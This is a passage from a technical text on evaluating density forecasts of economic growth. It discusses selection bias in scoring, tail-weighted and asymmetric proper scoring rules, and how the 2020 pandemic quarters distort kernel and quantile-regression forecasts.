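In the earlier example, a two-peaked density gained 0.30 in log score in 6 of 92 quarters. Suppose the gain in such quarters averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the forecasts are identical in all other quarters. A test would then need about 27 two-peaked quarters for the average gain to be 1.96 standard errors above zero. At 6 in every 92 quarters, collecting them would take just over a century.

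Evaluating only the forecasts made just before a slump rewards a forecaster who always predicts one, because it leaves out the false alarms. In the two-regime economy, suppose a forecaster predicts a slump every year, using the slump regime's Gaussian with mean −2% and standard deviation 2.5. When growth is −4%, this forecaster's log score is −2.2, against −4.1 for the correct density. Over all years, the average score is −3.4 for this forecaster and −2.15 for the correct density.

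The forecaster can avoid this by using only information available when the forecasts were made to choose which ones to score. For example, it is fair to compare models in every quarter when the NFCI was high, because that sample includes quarters when tight credit was not followed by a collapse in growth. Comparing models only in the quarters before a collapse is unfair because it leaves those out. Plots of predictive densities for 2008 and 2009 call for the same caution, since researchers chose those dates knowing what had happened.

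A score can also emphasise one tail without dropping any forecasts. The lower-tail CRPS used by Carriero and colleagues averages the penalties for 19 quantile forecasts, weighting the penalty at level $\tau$ by $(1-\tau)^2$. The score remains proper, and the 5% quantile gets 361 times the weight of the 95% quantile.

*Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) goes further and penalises errors differently in each direction. If the outcome is zero, the CRPS gives the same score to a Gaussian centred on −3 and one centred on 3 with the same variance. The paper's score has a parameter $c$ between 0 and 1. Values near 0 penalise a density most for lying too far to the right, and values near 1 for lying too far to the left. A treasury that fears unexpected slumps would choose a low value. The score is strictly proper for every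 $c$, so the true density still has the best expected score. The choice of $c$ can change the ranking of two wrong densities, but it reflects which errors the user most wants to avoid and is not evidence that growth is skewed.

### Two quarters in 2020

The pandemic added the most extreme observations in the US record. Growth was about −37% at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2020 and 29% in the third. Adding 2020 and 2021 to the sample, which starts in 1972, changed the skewness of growth from −0.37 to −2.49 and its kurtosis from 5.7 to 36.1. The Bai–Ng statistics in the table above remained insignificant because a moment that depends on one or two observations has a very large standard error. Lockdowns caused the fall and rebound, so we can learn little from them about how growth responds to tight credit.

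The pandemic quarters distort a kernel estimate first through its bandwidth. Suppose 192 earlier quarters had a mean of 2.7% and a standard deviation of 3 points. Adding just the two pandemic quarters would raise the standard deviation to 4.6 points and widen the bandwidth from Silverman's simple rule by about half, blurring the density for ordinary quarters. The bandwidth from the robust rule, which can use the interquartile range instead, would barely change.

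A conditional kernel density would also have no similar past quarters to draw on after growth of −37%, so its forecast for the next quarter would collapse to a single bump, as described earlier. With a bandwidth of 1.5 points, a past quarter with growth of −8% would get roughly half a million times the weight of one with −7%.

Quantile regression failed in a different way. In the one-quarter-ahead forecasts of Carriero and colleagues, the coefficient on current growth in the equation for the 95% quantile swung from 0.45 to −0.44 within two quarters. For the fourth quarter of 2020, the forecast 5% quantile was 13.5%, above the 95% quantile of −2.1%. The symmetric model with changing volatility gave a very wide range, from −20% to 23%, but its quantiles were in the right order.

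The pandemic also dominates any average score that includes it. The average penalty for quantile regression's 5% quantile forecasts was 0.17 over 1985–2019 and 0.50 over 1985–2021, so the eight quarters of 2020–2021 account for about two thirds of the total penalty. Including them moved the symmetric model from 14% worse than quantile regression at that quantile to 6% better. At the 95% quantile, the symmetric model's lead grew from 9% to 43%, but only the 9% lead was statistically significant.

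Financial data gave some warning in this episode. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues estimated densities for early 2020 using the information available at the start of February, March and April. By April, the densities from a model with financial variables had moved to the left, while those from a model without them had hardly changed, because no surveys or output data for March were available yet. But even the model with financial variables greatly underestimated the fall.
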